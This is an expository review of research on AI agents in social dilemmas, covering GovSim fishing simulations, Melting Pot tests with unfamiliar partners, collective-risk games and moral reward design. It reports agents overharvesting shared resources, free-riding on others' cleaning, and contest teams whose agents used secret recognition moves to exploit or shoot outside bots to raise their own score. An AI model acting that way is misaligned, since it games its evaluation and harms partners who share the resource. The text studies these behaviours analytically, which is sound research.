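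### What if everyone did that?

Universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. The idea goes back to Kant, and psychologists have found that people use it when they judge behaviour in social dilemmas. Piatti and colleagues expected it to help language models predict the consequences of taking too much. They added a sentence to each agent's memory: if everyone fishes more than *F* tons, the lake population will shrink next month. The program filled in *F* from the current stock.

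Average survival time rose by four months and each agent's total by 29 units. These averages leave out Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers did not test with the prompt because of its price, and two cases that had already reached the maximum survival time. The percentages of surviving runs show how uneven the effect was:

| Model | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 → 100 | 20 → 100 | 40 → 100 |
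| Qwen-110B | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 20 → 100 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 100 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 → 100 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

To universalize, an agent has to imagine all five fishers taking the amount it wants to take, subtract the total from the stock, double what remains and compare the result with the original stock. The added sentence gives the agent the answer, but it contains no claim that shrinking the stock would be wrong or unfair to the others. The number is as useful to a purely selfish fisher as to a conscientious one, because both want fish next month.

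Haiku's results at the lake fit this reading well. It could almost never find the limit by itself, but once it had the number, its groups survived every run. Llama-3-70B could already find the limit, so for it the sentence may have worked as a reminder when it was choosing.

GPT-4o's catches changed in the opposite direction. Its lake had survived every run without the prompt, but each fisher caught only 71 tons over the year. With the prompt, each caught 117. A call for restraint probably wouldn't have increased the catch by almost two-thirds, but a number could, because it gives timid fishers a reason to take more as well as giving greedy ones a reason to take less. Someone who thought through what happens if everyone takes ten tons would also learn that ten is safe, so GPT-4o's result doesn't rule out genuine universalization, though the agents didn't need to do that thinking.

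The sentence may also have solved a coordination problem. All five agents received the same number at the same time, before any discussion, and a number that everyone has seen is an obvious target. Separating these effects would take at least three prompts: one that asks what would happen if everyone did the same, without giving a number; one that states the limit without mentioning everyone; and one that gives the limit to a single fisher. If the plain limit worked as well as the original sentence, the moral framing would have added nothing.

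### Running GovSim again

In 2025 Curvo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment. They had about 70 hours of computing time, so they tested only the lake scenario and ran each set-up three times. The eight original models they retested all passed or failed as before. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o sustained the fish stock for the full year, while GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and the four Llama models depleted it within two months.

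They also tested newer models. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, survived every run and reached 99.5 per cent efficiency without help. GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen 2.5 models failed. With the universalization sentence, however, GPT-4o-mini survived every run, with exactly 120 tons per fisher and perfect equality. One would expect these totals if all five fishers had taken the ten tons that the sentence marked as safe.

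Curvo and colleagues attribute the earliest collapses mainly to the agents having to harvest before they can talk. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 also had to harvest first and still got through the first month. But conversation did help GPT-4o-mini when enough fish were left to save. When one GPT-4o-mini agent fished with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it took too much at first, then cut its catch after the others proposed a limit of ten tons each, and the lake lasted all year in every run. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake collapsed in the first month.

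One GPT-4o-mini fisher told its neighbours that it had taken 20 tons because it thought this "might help me get ahead". The stated motive is selfish, but the plan served that motive poorly, and the fisher dropped the plan as soon as a neighbour explained the consequences. An agent can be both selfish and short-sighted, and here correcting the short-sightedness was enough to change its behaviour.

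In another version, the agents share a house in which trash piles up, and each must spend time and resources to remove it. Nearly all the models kept the house liveable for twelve months, including most of those that had emptied the lake. Curvo and colleagues call the two versions mathematically equivalent and suggest that the models may be more averse to losses than attracted by gains. Another possible explanation is that some models tend to choose large numbers, which would empty the lake but keep the house clean, regardless of any aversion to losses. The trash version also requires agents to work rather than hold back, which makes it closer to Cleanup than to a commons.

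### Current models

GovSim's 2024 scores come from models that are now several generations old, and the claim that language models can't sustain a commons is too broad for the evidence of 2026. In the game with equal powers that Borah ran before adding bosses and kings, five of the six models in the main results sustained the pool for all twelve rounds in every run. The exception, OpenAI's o4-mini, did so in 40 per cent of its runs. GPT-4o-mini was among the five, although it had emptied the GovSim lake in month one.

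Restraint is much easier to justify in Borah's game than in GovSim. If all four agents take 15 dollars a round, the pool stays at 120. An agent that takes 30 instead gains 1.25 dollars in that round, since it also receives a quarter of whatever stays in the pool. The next round then opens with 90 dollars, and if everyone takes 15 again, the agent earns 7.50 less than it would have. The game's limit of 30 dollars per agent also prevents any one agent from ruining the pool in a single round. In GovSim, an agent fishing with four restrained partners can gain 50 tons at once. A perfect record in Borah's game therefore shows that a model can manage a shared pool under mild temptation, and it is not directly comparable with a GovSim score.

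The best models still fail under harder conditions. Guo and colleagues tested eight recent models in *OpenSocialJax*, where the agents can't talk and have to discover some of the rules through play. Each model controlled all five agents in three episodes of five trials each. In OpenHarvest, every team exhausted the orchard in every trial. Most earned little more than a scripted policy that eats each apple as soon as it can, and their orchards lasted no longer in the fifth trial than in the first.

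These teams kept learning which apple colours and stages gave the most reward. That knowledge could make them better at harvesting but not at conserving, because an apple's reward and its regrowth rate follow separate hidden rules. Measuring how well each agent understood regrowth would give better evidence of whether it could have foreseen the collapse.

Claude Opus 5.5 is the most instructive case because it worked out that it should wait for apples to regrow. Its orchards lasted much longer than the other models', and longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of its agents concluded that waiting wasn't worthwhile because other agents would strip the patches first. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". The rivals were four other copies of Claude Opus 5.5. All five understood the value of waiting and had shown some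 willingness to do it, but they had no way to tell each other so or exchange promises. This looks like a failure to coordinate, although confirming that would require running the experiment with agents that can talk to each other.

OpenCleanup gives examples of other causes. Guo and colleagues measure how widely a team shares the cleaning by squaring each agent's share of the work, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the sum. A team of five equal cleaners scores 5, and a team with a lone cleaner scores 1. If two agents do 40 per cent each and two others do 10 per cent each, the score is about 2.9. The score fell over the trials for nearly every model. In the teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and two other models, total cleaning and earnings fell as well. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Its plan accounted for the need to clean but left the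 work to others, which comes close to plain unwillingness.

Having fewer cleaners does not always mean that agents are free-riding. With Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemma 4 31B, cleaning also became concentrated among fewer agents, but total cleaning and earnings stayed high, so their agents may have specialised. Qwen3.5-4B was the only model whose agents came to share the cleaning more widely. Guo and colleagues think its agents were slow to master the tools, in which case they were idle early on because they were unable to clean.

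### Controls that separate the causes

The clearest control is to give one agent the whole resource, as Perolat and colleagues did in 2017 with the lone learner that nearly mastered the small map. A lone agent has nobody to exploit or distrust. If it depletes the resource, it harms only its own later harvest, so the likely causes are poor foresight or too little weight on the future. If it succeeds, the learning method can cope with delayed regrowth in at least one setting.

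The single-agent control needs a small map because a lone agent can't eat every apple on the large map of the main experiment, so its success there would not have been evidence of restraint. On the small map, even an agent moving at random sometimes eats them all. But because the map also changes, the control doesn't isolate the effect of other agents being present. Willis and colleagues came closer by comparing groups of different sizes in Commons Harvest.

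For a language model, the equivalent is a lake with one fisher. The model can take 50 tons a month for eleven months and 100 in the twelfth, for a total of 650, or take 100 at once and get nothing more. GovSim's test of individual choice is similar but keeps four other fishers in the prompt, so a model may still overfish because it predicts that they will. A useful second step is to add four programmed partners that each take ten tons every month, and to tell the model this. The selfish fisher's best plan then applies exactly, and the model has to work out its own share without predicting what the others will do.

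Comprehension questions are easy to ask, either before play, as GovSim did, or just before each harvest. The later timing helps with cases such as Llama-3-70B, which could find the limit in a test but chose as if it had not. If an agent correctly forecasts the collapse and then causes it, ignorance is a poor explanation for its choice. The question may change behaviour by drawing attention to the future, so some runs should leave it out.

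| Control | What it rules out | What overharvesting would then suggest |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | Greed towards others and distrust of them | Poor foresight, or little concern for the future |
| Partners known to take ten tons | Uncertainty about the others | Trouble finding its own share, or little concern for the future |
| The limit stated plainly | Not knowing the limit | Distrust, selfishness or failure to use the information |
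| Conversation before the first harvest | Having no chance to agree | Selfishness, or a misunderstanding that the group shares |
| Partners that repair the damage | A selfish reason for restraint | Selfishness, if the agent has passed the other tests |

The control with forgiving partners is the only one in which a capable selfish agent gains by overharvesting well before the end. If an agent manages its own lake, knows the limit and still takes 20 tons whenever its partners will make up the loss, confusion is an unlikely explanation. An agent that keeps to 10 tons under the same conditions gives up 36 tons over the year, which neither good arithmetic nor ordinary self-interest can explain.

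## Whether cooperation survives new partners, new framings and human comparison

The agents in most of these experiments had trained together for thousands of episodes or were copies of a single language model. A good score from such a group is weak evidence of how any one member would behave with other partners. Suppose researchers train two separate pairs of agents in Cleanup, and in each pair one agent learns to clean the river and the other to eat apples. Each pair gathers 100 apples. If the researchers then pair the two eaters, the river stays dirty and no apples grow. The two cleaners also gather nothing, because neither visits the orchard. The four policies have not changed, so the 100 apples measured how well two particular policies worked together.

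Agents that train together are likely to become suited to one another, because each adapts to the neighbours it happens to have. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn in *Melting Pot 2.0* that researchers who never test agents with unfamiliar partners can mistake this mutual adjustment for progress. Copies of a language model have a similar advantage with each other, because they tend to make similar choices when given the same prompt.

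### Residents and visitors

Melting Pot tests agents with new partners in a familiar environment. Designers may train the agents under test, called the focal population, on the map for as long as they like and by any method. The test then adds agents from a background population that the focal agents have never met. Each scenario specifies a map, a background population and the number of agents from each population. In resident mode the focal agents are the majority, so the scenario tests whether their conventions hold up when a few outsiders join. In visitor mode they are the minority and have to fit in with an established group. The score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average return of the focal agents alone.

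The background agents, or bots, also learn by reinforcement. To give a bot a particular habit, its designers add rewards during training, and they sometimes write a short script that switches between several learned habits. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Clean Up bot that cleans only while other players are cleaning. This method saves a lot of human work, and the first edition, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, already had about 85 scenarios.

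### Five residents and two pacifists

One scenario uses the open version of Commons Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly than in the early versions of the game. The chance of regrowth per step is 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none. A site with one apple nearby takes a thousand steps on average to recover. Five focal agents share the map with two bots that overharvest but never fire the time-out beam, because they were penalized for using it during training.

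A greedy focal group joins the bots in stripping the map of apples. A group that learned restraint among equally restrained partners also does badly, because the bots eat the apples it leaves. This group may have had an excellent score in training, where it never had a reason to use the beam. According to Agapiou and colleagues, the focal agents have to harvest sustainably and also use the beam on any bot that comes too close to a patch.

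In a companion scenario, the two bots shoot readily and dodge well. A focal group that copes with the pacifists but fails here may have poor aim rather than too little restraint, so it helps to compare its scores in the two scenarios.

A scenario may include strangers without requiring cooperation with them. In the partnership version of Commons Harvest, guarding a room takes two agents. One scenario places a single focal agent with six bots that guard their own door and harvest sustainably, so the focal agent has to work with a stranger. In another, two of the five focal agents start inside the room together and can do well by trusting each other and keeping everyone else out.

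The score also leaves out the bots' rewards. Suppose that the five focal residents gather 80 apples each and the two visiting bots gather 60 each. If the residents shoot the bots more often, they might gather 85 each and leave the bots with 5 each. The score would rise from 80 to 85, while the total harvest would fall from 520 apples to 435. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores how agents divide the rewards. They suggest also measuring the bots' average return and how evenly the bots share any benefit or harm from the focal agents.

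### Passwords in the Melting Pot contest

In 2023 more than 600 people entered a contest that used Melting Pot. The organisers chose four games: Clean Up, a Prisoner's Dilemma arena, a game about planting berries and a game about claiming territory. They did not include Commons Harvest, so the contest provides evidence about cooperation with strangers in general, but only indirect evidence about restraint. Entries from 23 teams reached the final, where they faced 51 new scenarios. Eight teams beat the best baseline from *Melting Pot 2.0*.

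Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the high score* that the winning entry was a set of hand-written rules for each game. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes an entry of this kind from Marlshmallows, one of the top six teams. In Clean Up, its agents first line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line eat apples for the rest of the episode. Cleaners leave to eat when they have seen no dirt for 20 steps or when enough other players are in the water, and they return to the river when they run out of apples.

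In the territory game, the same team's agents begin by turning and firing in a fixed sequence, which they use to recognise one another. They treat any neighbour that doesn't do the same as a bot and try to shoot it, while leaving one another alone. In a Clean Up scenario described in the appendix, the bots clean once a focal agent starts cleaning. The focal agents line up to recognise each other, get the bots to start cleaning, and then eat apples while the bots work.

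Another team, rookie, wanted its agents to cooperate with each other but only weakly with bots, or even to defect against them. In the berry game, its agents were supposed to mark themselves with an unpopular colour, but the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue, and the agents scored poorly.

These teams did what the score rewarded. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals while also promoting social welfare, yet they ranked the teams by focal return alone. They chose scenarios in which an agent can benefit both itself and the group, but it can often benefit itself at the bots' expense too.

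Tešić and colleagues tried to separate social skill from general competence, using the organisers' labels for each scenario's social demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. For each entry, they estimated an ability for each of seven demands and a base chance. The expected score on a scenario is the product of seven numbers, one per demand, with the ability used if the scenario has that demand and the base chance used if it doesn't. With a base chance of 0.95, the expected score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, on a scenario with no demands. If the scenario has one demand and the entry's ability for it is 0.5, the expected score is 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.37.

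The top entries had high base chances of success, so they did especially well in scenarios with few social demands. Some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The estimates are rough because some demands appear in only a few scenarios and the labels overlap. For example, teaching and sanctioning occur in exactly the same scenarios, so their effects can't be separated. The results give good reason to doubt that the contest's ranking reflects cooperativeness, but they are too uncertain to support a new ranking.

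*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) presents the Concordia Contest for language-model agents, which also judges them by how well they keep cooperating with unfamiliar partners.

### A greedy newcomer at the lake

GovSim's closest equivalent to a resident scenario is an experiment in which Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents interact for three months, then added a selfish newcomer that had not observed those months.

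| Measure | Ordinary runs | With the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average total per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Efficiency | 55.0% | 31.3% |
| Equality score, times 100 | 94.4 | 71.7 |

When a newcomer joined, the number of surviving runs fell from eight of 15 to five of 15, with five runs in each of the three stories. If the newcomer made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time. All the measures moved in the same direction, though part of the drop in equality comes from the newcomer's late arrival.

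The newcomer also differed from the others in being both selfish and new. Adding a fifth agent with ordinary instructions in month four would show how much of the damage came from unfamiliarity. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large amount in its first month and cut back after talking with the others. GovSim therefore also tests whether residents can teach a newcomer their rules, which Melting Pot can't do because its bots can't be persuaded.

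### Hundreds of agents

Calling a language model for every move becomes expensive in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this by having each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies with either a selfish or a collective attitude. Each model wrote 512 programs per attitude for each of three games. The programs then played in groups of up to 256, and each had access only to how many players had cooperated in earlier rounds.

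One of the games is a commons with *n* players. Each round, a restrained player takes 1/(2*n*) of the stock and an intensive one takes 1/*n*. If everyone shows restraint, half the stock remains and grows back completely, but if everyone harvests intensively, nothing remains and the game is effectively over.

Suppose four players share a full stock of 16, and each takes 2 a round when all show restraint. If one player harvests intensively for a single round, that player takes 4, and the stock recovers only to 13.5 by the next round. If all four then show restraint, the stock gradually returns to 16, and the player who took the extra 2 loses about 0.7 over the later rounds. In a group of 64 with a stock of 256, that player still gains 2 but loses only about 0.03, because the other 63 bear most of the loss.

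Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who told one another their model, attitude and results, and who tended to copy those doing better. In the larger groups, the populations became mostly selfish and earned low total rewards. The three models also differed considerably in how well their strategies did among themselves. For Claude and Gemini, the selfish and collective strategies were much more alike in the commons game than in the other two, so a user who asked for a collective strategy might get one that behaves much like a selfish one.

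The assistants could not talk to one another, punish one another or agree on a limit. Willis and colleagues present the result as showing where imitation tends to lead, and make no claim about how soon any real population would get there. But the problem can arise even when agents can work out the consequences, because each user copies whatever earns more, and in a large group that is often the strategy that takes more.

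### Contributions that stay the same

A model that appears cooperative when playing with copies of itself may be responding sensibly to cooperative partners, or it may do the same thing whoever its partners are. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with a collective-risk game, a kind of public goods dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total reaches 120, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*.

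If each player contributes 20, the group reaches the target and everyone keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect 40(1 − *p*), which is 36 at a risk of 10 per cent and 4 at a risk of 90 per cent. The group therefore does better by contributing nothing when the risk is below one half and by meeting the target when it is above.

Four of the five models contributed roughly 20 at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, although this could only lose them money. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which plan had the higher expected payoff at each level of risk, but they still contributed about the same amount.

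The models also adapted poorly to partners. When five scripted partners never contributed, a model could put in at most 40 of the 120 units needed. When the partners always contributed 4 units, they reached the target without the model's help. The best response in both cases was to contribute nothing, but none of the models did so consistently. Two models kept contributing even after the result was certain. In mixed groups, one agent that stopped contributing in the last round could cause an otherwise successful group to fail.

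The effects of selection also depended on the population. Everyone in a group faces the same catastrophe, so an agent that contributes less than another member can expect to earn at least as much. When all the agents played in one group and imitated whoever earned more, the least generous model did best and groups succeeded less often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. This doesn't contradict the results of Willis and colleagues, because they enlarged the groups that shared a resource, while Huynh and colleagues kept the group at six and enlarged the population it was drawn from.

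### The same game in other words

Researchers can test whether a language model is repeating a lesson learned from Hardin by changing the wording of a dilemma while keeping the payoffs the same. Wording has already been shown to affect some models a great deal, both in GovSim's three stories and with Teo's four names for a penalty.

Huynh and colleagues varied the wording more systematically. Their basic prompt calls the shared pool a "climate account", says the group "must" reach the target and describes the game as a collective-risk social dilemma. It also includes two hints at an equal split but never states the player's goal. When the researchers replaced the loaded words with plain ones, such as "a shared account", the models still contributed at zero risk. When they added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered, most models contributed less. Only GPT-5.6 Luna then went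 from contributing little at low risk to contributing a fair share at high risk. Without a stated goal, the models had apparently acted as if the goal were to benefit the group, so some of their contributions came from an ambiguity in the instructions.

Statements about how agents relate to each other can affect results as much as the story does. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen and colleagues added statements to GovSim's fishery about how favourably the agents regarded each other, how much they trusted each other or how they responded to each other's proposals. All the agents could read these statements before fishing began. With three agents, entirely positive relations produced better scores than entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and relation, with confidence intervals for the difference above zero. The score gives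 some weight to GovSim's over-usage measure, which is doubtful.

Telling agents that their relations were positive did not always produce better results than not mentioning relations. With five agents, Llama-3.3-70B improved substantially in several set-ups, GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B sometimes did worse. Telling agents that their relations were neutral also gave different results from not mentioning relations, so adding a line such as "you have no particular feelings about the others" as a control changes the experiment.

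A model might recognise a famous game from its numbers even when the wording has changed. A stronger test keeps the familiar story but changes the rules so that the usual answer is wrong. In the zero-risk version of the collective-risk game, for example, the prompt still describes a disaster, but the probability of it happening is zero.

The GovSim lake could work the same way. If a hatchery refilled the lake to 100 tons every month whatever the fishers left, each of the five could safely take 20 tons a month. A model that stopped at 10 would give up half its possible catch without helping the lake. If the fish grew by only half each month instead of doubling, catches of 10 tons each would empty the lake in month three. A model that understood the rules, rather than repeating a remembered answer, would change its catch in both cases.

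Neither version would show whether a model behaves better because it suspects a test, which would require a commons inside an ordinary task. Willis and colleagues describe a realistic case where many AI assistants share an online service with limited capacity, and each can slow it down for the others. If a model shows restraint at the lake but overloads the service with requests, its lake score poorly predicts its behavior in use.

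### Groups that look human

Some researchers also use language models as stand-ins for people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a network. In each round, a player made one choice that applied to all its neighbours. With each neighbour, it earned 7 if both cooperated, 10 if it defected while the neighbour cooperated, and nothing if the neighbour defected. The game has no shared stock, but it allows a direct comparison between people and models under the same rules.

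The researchers tried nine open-weight models on a regular grid of 625 players and continued with a version of Llama 4, whose cooperation came closest to the human level. Its groups showed the same early decline as the human groups, and then levelled off as they did. The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets:

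| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Regular grid, neighbours reshuffled | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, neighbours reshuffled | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The models' averages are fairly close to the human ones, though some of the agreement on the regular grid comes from choosing the model that fit best there. Individual agents resemble people much less. On that grid, some people cooperated far more than others, while the Llama agents differed little from one another. The models also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done in the previous round. Having a fifth of the players choose at random brought some results closer to the human ones, but did not remove this difference.

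Simulated players that match only a group's total catch could badly mislead someone designing rules for a commons. Five fishers catch 40 tons in total if each takes eight tons, or if four take five tons each and one takes 20. A limit of ten tons per fisher would change nothing in the first group but would halve the largest catch in the second.

### A rule for real people

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, designed a rule with simulated players and then tested it on people. In their game, a common pool holds up to 200 units, and a manager divides some or all of it among four players each round. The players decide how much of their share to return. Whatever they return grows by 40 per cent and goes back into the pool. (The formula in the main text would make it grow by 140 per cent, but the players' instructions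 and the methods section give 40.) If the manager hands out all 200 units, the players must return about 143 to refill the pool.

The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people, using several hundred games with human players. A reinforcement learning agent then took the role of manager and practised on these virtual players, with the total amount that players kept as its reward. Finally, 40 new groups of people played under the learned manager, and 40 groups played under each of three simpler rules:

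| How the manager divides the pool | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | 5% |
| In proportion to what each player last returned | 60% | 0% |
| Halfway between these rules | 30% | 30% |
| By the learned policy | 65% | 55% |

(Koster and colleagues give the last figure as 55 per cent of the surviving games. But 65 per cent of 40 is 26 games, and 55 per cent of 26 is not close to a whole number, so the figure probably refers to all 40.)

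Equal division let players keep everything they received and live off what others returned. Proportional division permanently excluded such players, because anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round and so had nothing to return. Many of these games ended with a single player maintaining the pool. The learned manager produced about 150 per cent more surplus than the proportional rule, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 instead of nearly 0.4. When players returned nothing, it typically cut them off for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was full.

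Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a rule they could explain to players. The manager divides a share *w* of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to the last returns, with *w* = (*R*/200)²², where *R* is the size of the pool. At 200 units, everyone gets 50. At 180 units, *w* is only about 0.1, so if one player returned nothing and the other three returned equal amounts, that player gets about 4 units and the others get about 59 each. A player who has returned nothing can therefore start again once the others have rebuilt the pool.

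In a second experiment with people, this rule produced about as much surplus as the learned manager and divided it more equally. A retrained manager later earned more than the simple rule, but players still preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. As players gained experience over three games in a row, the surplus grew under the retrained manager and fell under the proportional rule.

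The virtual players predicted the outcomes for human groups closely, even under rules they had not trained on. They had a clear advantage over the Llama agents because they had learned from people playing the same game. Koster and colleagues compared them with people mainly on group results such as total surplus and inequality, so the virtual players may still have been wrong about individuals. The rule's success with people doesn't depend on the virtual players' accuracy, because new participants tested it directly. These participants were online volunteers who played for small bonuses and could not talk to or punish one another, so it is still unclear whether the rule would work in a fishing village.

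## From behaviour in the game to moral motive

An agent that leaves the last apples on a patch, or takes only ten tons when its partners would compensate if it took twenty, looks considerate. Calling its behaviour moral is a stronger claim, because people judge an act partly by the reason for it. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date, and cites research in which people judged such helping to be worse than not helping at all.

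The inference from the game to moral behaviour needs five premises:

1. The agent restrains itself, shares, or punishes wrongdoers.
2. Doing so costs it something.
3. It does so out of regard for others, and not for reward, from fear of sanctions or by habit.
4. The tendency holds when circumstances change.
5. Such a tendency is at least part of moral behaviour.

### Acts and their costs

A log of movements and catches may not show whether an agent restrained itself, because the same log could result from clumsiness or from a reply that the program failed to read. Controls for ability and foresight can settle the question fairly well, as the trigger test can for punishment.

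It is harder to establish that an agent sacrifices anything by cooperating. Restraint at the GovSim lake is usually in a selfish fisher's interest until the final month, so researchers must look at the few choices where a selfish agent and a considerate one would differ. Even then, a language model playing a fisher doesn't eat the fish or spend the money they bring in, so giving up 36 tons just lowers a number in a transcript. People in laboratory games also play for tokens, but they exchange them for cash.

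The best reply is to make the sacrifice interfere with something the model is otherwise working towards. Suppose several coding agents with separate task lists share a limited computing budget. An agent that leaves capacity for the others finishes fewer of its own tasks. It gives up progress towards the goal that guides the rest of its behaviour, even if it does not feel the loss.

Whether a learning agent has sacrificed anything depends on which reward one counts. The useful measure is the number of apples it forgoes, regardless of any other reward it gets. If one counts total reward instead, an agent with a guilt term may give up an apple and come out ahead, because doing so avoids a penalty. Concluding that it sacrificed nothing would also imply that people who give willingly sacrifice nothing, since they can be said to prefer giving.

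### Fair dealing in a grid world

Regard for others is the hardest premise to support, because reward, fear and habit can all produce the same behaviour. One approach is to build agents whose motives are known and see how they behave. In *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, the philosopher Julia Haas (2020) proposed using grid worlds to study moral cognition in this way. In her example, an agent learns to trade off profit against fairness, as people do in economists' bargaining experiments. She argues that the principles of reinforcement learning can help explain human moral cognition, and that the resulting psychology can then guide the design of artificial systems. In the test her title refers to, judges compare moral choices without knowing which came from a person and which from a machine.

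A fair offer is weak evidence of fair-mindedness when the other side can retaliate. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) trained learning agents against a simulated responder, and the agents adapted their behaviour to the responder's emotional state. An agent that offers more to an angry responder may care about the anger or may only be protecting its own share. Dictator-style games avoid this problem because the other player cannot respond.

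### Rewards modelled on moral theories

Haas's agent has to learn a balance between two values. A more direct method is to write a moral theory into the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed attempts to make learning agents behave ethically and found that researchers most often changed the reward function. Few teams used the same tests. The only kind of test that had become common was the fair sharing of resources among several agents, which researchers scored by whether the community could support all its members. This score measures the outcome but doesn't show what motivated the agents.

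Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared several moral rewards in the same games. Pairs of agents played 10,000 rounds, and each agent could see only the pair's previous moves. The researchers repeated every pairing 100 times. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 1. The agents learned from these rewards:

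| Outcome for the agent | Selfish | Utilitarian (sum of payoffs) | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| It cooperates, partner defects | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 |
| It defects, partner cooperates | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both defect | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The equality reward is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between the two payoffs to their sum. A deontological agent, which follows a duty, loses 5 if it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise gets zero. A mixed agent combines equality and kindness, which Tennant and colleagues class as virtues.

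By the end of training, the selfish agent always defected. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents always cooperated, so they did well with each other, but the selfish agent exploited them every time. The equality agent defected against the selfish one, and two equality agents ended in mutual defection in half their runs. This happened because, as the table shows, equality is perfect whenever both agents make the same move, even if both do badly. With longer training, the equality agent slowly learned to cooperate.

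The agents that always cooperated had different rewards, so an observer who saw only their moves could not tell them apart. A change to the game would distinguish some of them. Suppose the designers swapped the effects of the two buttons, so that pressing "cooperate" did what defecting used to do. After further training, the utilitarian agent would switch buttons, because its reward depends on what both players receive. The kind agent would keep pressing "cooperate", because it is rewarded for pressing that button whether or not anyone benefits.

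The deontological agent cooperated with a selfish partner in every run, although nothing in its reward favours doing so. Once a partner has defected, the agent's rule gives zero for either move. Its estimates of future reward are also equal, because they start at zero and cooperating never changes them. Its cooperation therefore probably reflects how the program breaks ties, and may not be evidence of a commitment to duty.

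Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their agents implement very simplified versions of ethical systems. They also consider it risky in practice to impose any one theory on agents without considering whom those agents will meet. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) argues against relying only on rules written in advance, which are hard to state precisely and may conflict. It describes an alternative in which agents learn morality from experience and interaction.

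### Does a guilt term amount to concern?

An obvious objection is that all these agents merely maximise their reward. A programmer subtracts a penalty whenever the agent gets ahead of the others, and the agent learns to avoid the penalty. On this view, its helping is no more moral than fastening a seat belt to stop the car beeping.

But people did not choose their basic motives either, and where a motive came from is a separate matter from what it is directed at. Evolution and upbringing gave most parents a strong concern for their children, yet we don't conclude that parents care only about satisfying a built-in drive. The eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler made a similar point about pleasure. Someone may enjoy helping a friend, but the enjoyment depends on already wanting the friend to do well.

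The complaint also fails to distinguish training from use. Training uses reward to adjust an agent's network, and researchers usually test the agent after these adjustments have stopped. Mao and colleagues point out that their agents' behaviour at test time does not depend on a reward signal. Calling such an agent a reward maximiser describes how it acquired its behaviour, without establishing what its network represents or what the agent pursues when it acts.

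Haas extends the comparison with people by treating the mind as evaluative. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, a report on her seminar, suggests that if evidence supports this view, old assumptions about whether artificial agents can have moral cognition are open to revision.

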